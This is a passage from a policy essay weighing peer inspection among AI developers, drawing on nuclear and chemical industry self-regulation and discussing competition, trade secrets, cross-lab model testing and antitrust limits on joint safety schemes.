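### How much depended on not competing

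In the invented example, utilities that don't compete can't win one another's customers, so G is zero. With an expected loss of 20 from another utility's accident and the other numbers unchanged, the gain from inspecting is 4. No utility would pay 5 to inspect alone, but five utilities would all benefit from a joint inspectorate. Without competition, then, the only reason left to inspect is that utilities share the blame for one another's accidents.

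The lack of competition probably helped more with honesty. A utility with its own service area lost no customers by showing a visiting engineer what had gone wrong, and the engineer's employer couldn't profit by leaking it. If the five firms competed, each would gain customers worth 15 when a rival was publicly disgraced. An inspector who found a problem would be tempted to publicise it, and managers who expected that would hide problems from inspectors.

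Later events suggest that peer inspection can survive some competition. From the late 1990s, about half of US reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety improved after these sales. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so owners who sold at market prices had strong reasons to avoid breakdowns.

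This is an imperfect test because INPO and the NRC were already well established. Competing owners might never have agreed to create INPO. Electricity is also the same whichever reactor produces it, so an inspector learns little that would help win a rival's customers. INPO probably depended more on shared blame and the NRC than on the absence of competition, although competition would have made it harder to start.

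### Inspecting a rival AI developer

AI developers resemble the chemical companies in that the public may blame all of them for one company's accident. A serious accident at one developer could bring stricter laws for the others, including those that had tested carefully. A developer that expects this has a reason to care about its rivals' diligence, even if it would gain no customers by exposing a careless rival.

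AI developers also compete hard for the same customers, which could make inspecting one another worthwhile when there are only a few leading developers. But a developer whose only reason to check its rivals is that it would share the blame for their failures might decide, as chemical companies could, that improving the industry's image is cheaper.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to peer inspection among AI developers than they were among nuclear utilities. An engineer who spent a week inside a rival AI lab could learn which training methods worked and take that knowledge back to their own employer. Careful developers have as much to lose from this as careless ones, so refusing to admit rivals is weak evidence of carelessness. A joint body with permanent staff would be less likely to leak secrets than one that borrows people from competitors, as INPO does, but it would lose some of the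 expertise that makes peer monitoring attractive.

Developers can avoid the problem by testing a rival's finished models from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in a joint pilot in 2025, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as an example of safety testing between labs. Such tests can't show whether the developer skipped its own tests or ignored a warning, the kind of conduct INPO's visits were meant to catch.

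The leading companies also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share safety information, but Felstead notes that very few details are public. Sharing warnings could shorten the detection lag for dangers that a company is willing to report, but it helps much less when a company wants to hide something.

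### What antitrust law allows

A peer monitoring scheme needs some way to punish careless members, but antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition, limits the options. Lenox explains that companies can't jointly boycott a competitor or raise its costs, and that fines on members would probably worry regulators. Companies also can't force outsiders to join. The main penalty left is expulsion, which hurts a company only if membership is valuable.

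Membership was valuable to the chemical distributors because their suppliers cared about it. Lenox suggests that governments could make membership more valuable by favouring members when they buy goods or issue permits, provided that the programme screens out bad firms. If a government bought AI systems only from developers who accept peer inspection, an expelled developer would lose those sales even if the developers had no agreement to punish one another. The policy would also shut out a careful newcomer if the established companies controlled admission. Some antitrust experts suspect that leading firms use industry codes to drive out cheaper rivals.

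The law is more lenient towards some kinds of cooperation than others. The FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, has described how enforcers became more receptive to industry self-regulation as they came to understand its benefits. Until 2024, the two agencies had joint guidelines that recognised that competitors sometimes need to work together and that this may benefit consumers.

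Felstead argues that legal uncertainty may deter AI developers even from cooperation that would be legal. Anthropic asked the government in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. The legal concerns Felstead examines are limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. Of the common proposals, a joint pause carries the most legal risk because it directly limits output. Sharing test methods or accident reports seems much safer, as long as the companies leave out prices and launch plans. Inspection carries an intermediate risk because an inspector may see when a rival intends to release its next model.

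In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

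Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives away from any discussion of pace. It is a weaker reason to avoid joint inspections of diligence, since each company would still decide for itself what to build and when to sell it. In practice, though, inspections are hard to separate from discussions of pace. An inspector who says a model needs three more months of testing is also recommending a delay that would benefit a competitor.

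Felstead proposes new legislation based on existing US frameworks for information sharing and joint research, and clearer guidance from regulators. Lenox considers going further by having the state let leading firms punish those that don't comply, but warns that the state would have to weigh the benefit against the danger of price collusion. That danger is serious in AI, where a few companies already dominate and any of them could call a troublesome newcomer unsafe.

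King and Lenox would leave punishment to informed outsiders, partly so that companies can't use it against their competitors. A joint AI inspectorate could follow INPO's example by correcting most problems in private and reporting to the government any developer that resists correction. The companies would then not have to agree among themselves to punish anyone. But the government would need the power to act on the report, and the White House Accord, which carries no legal penalty, does not give it that power.
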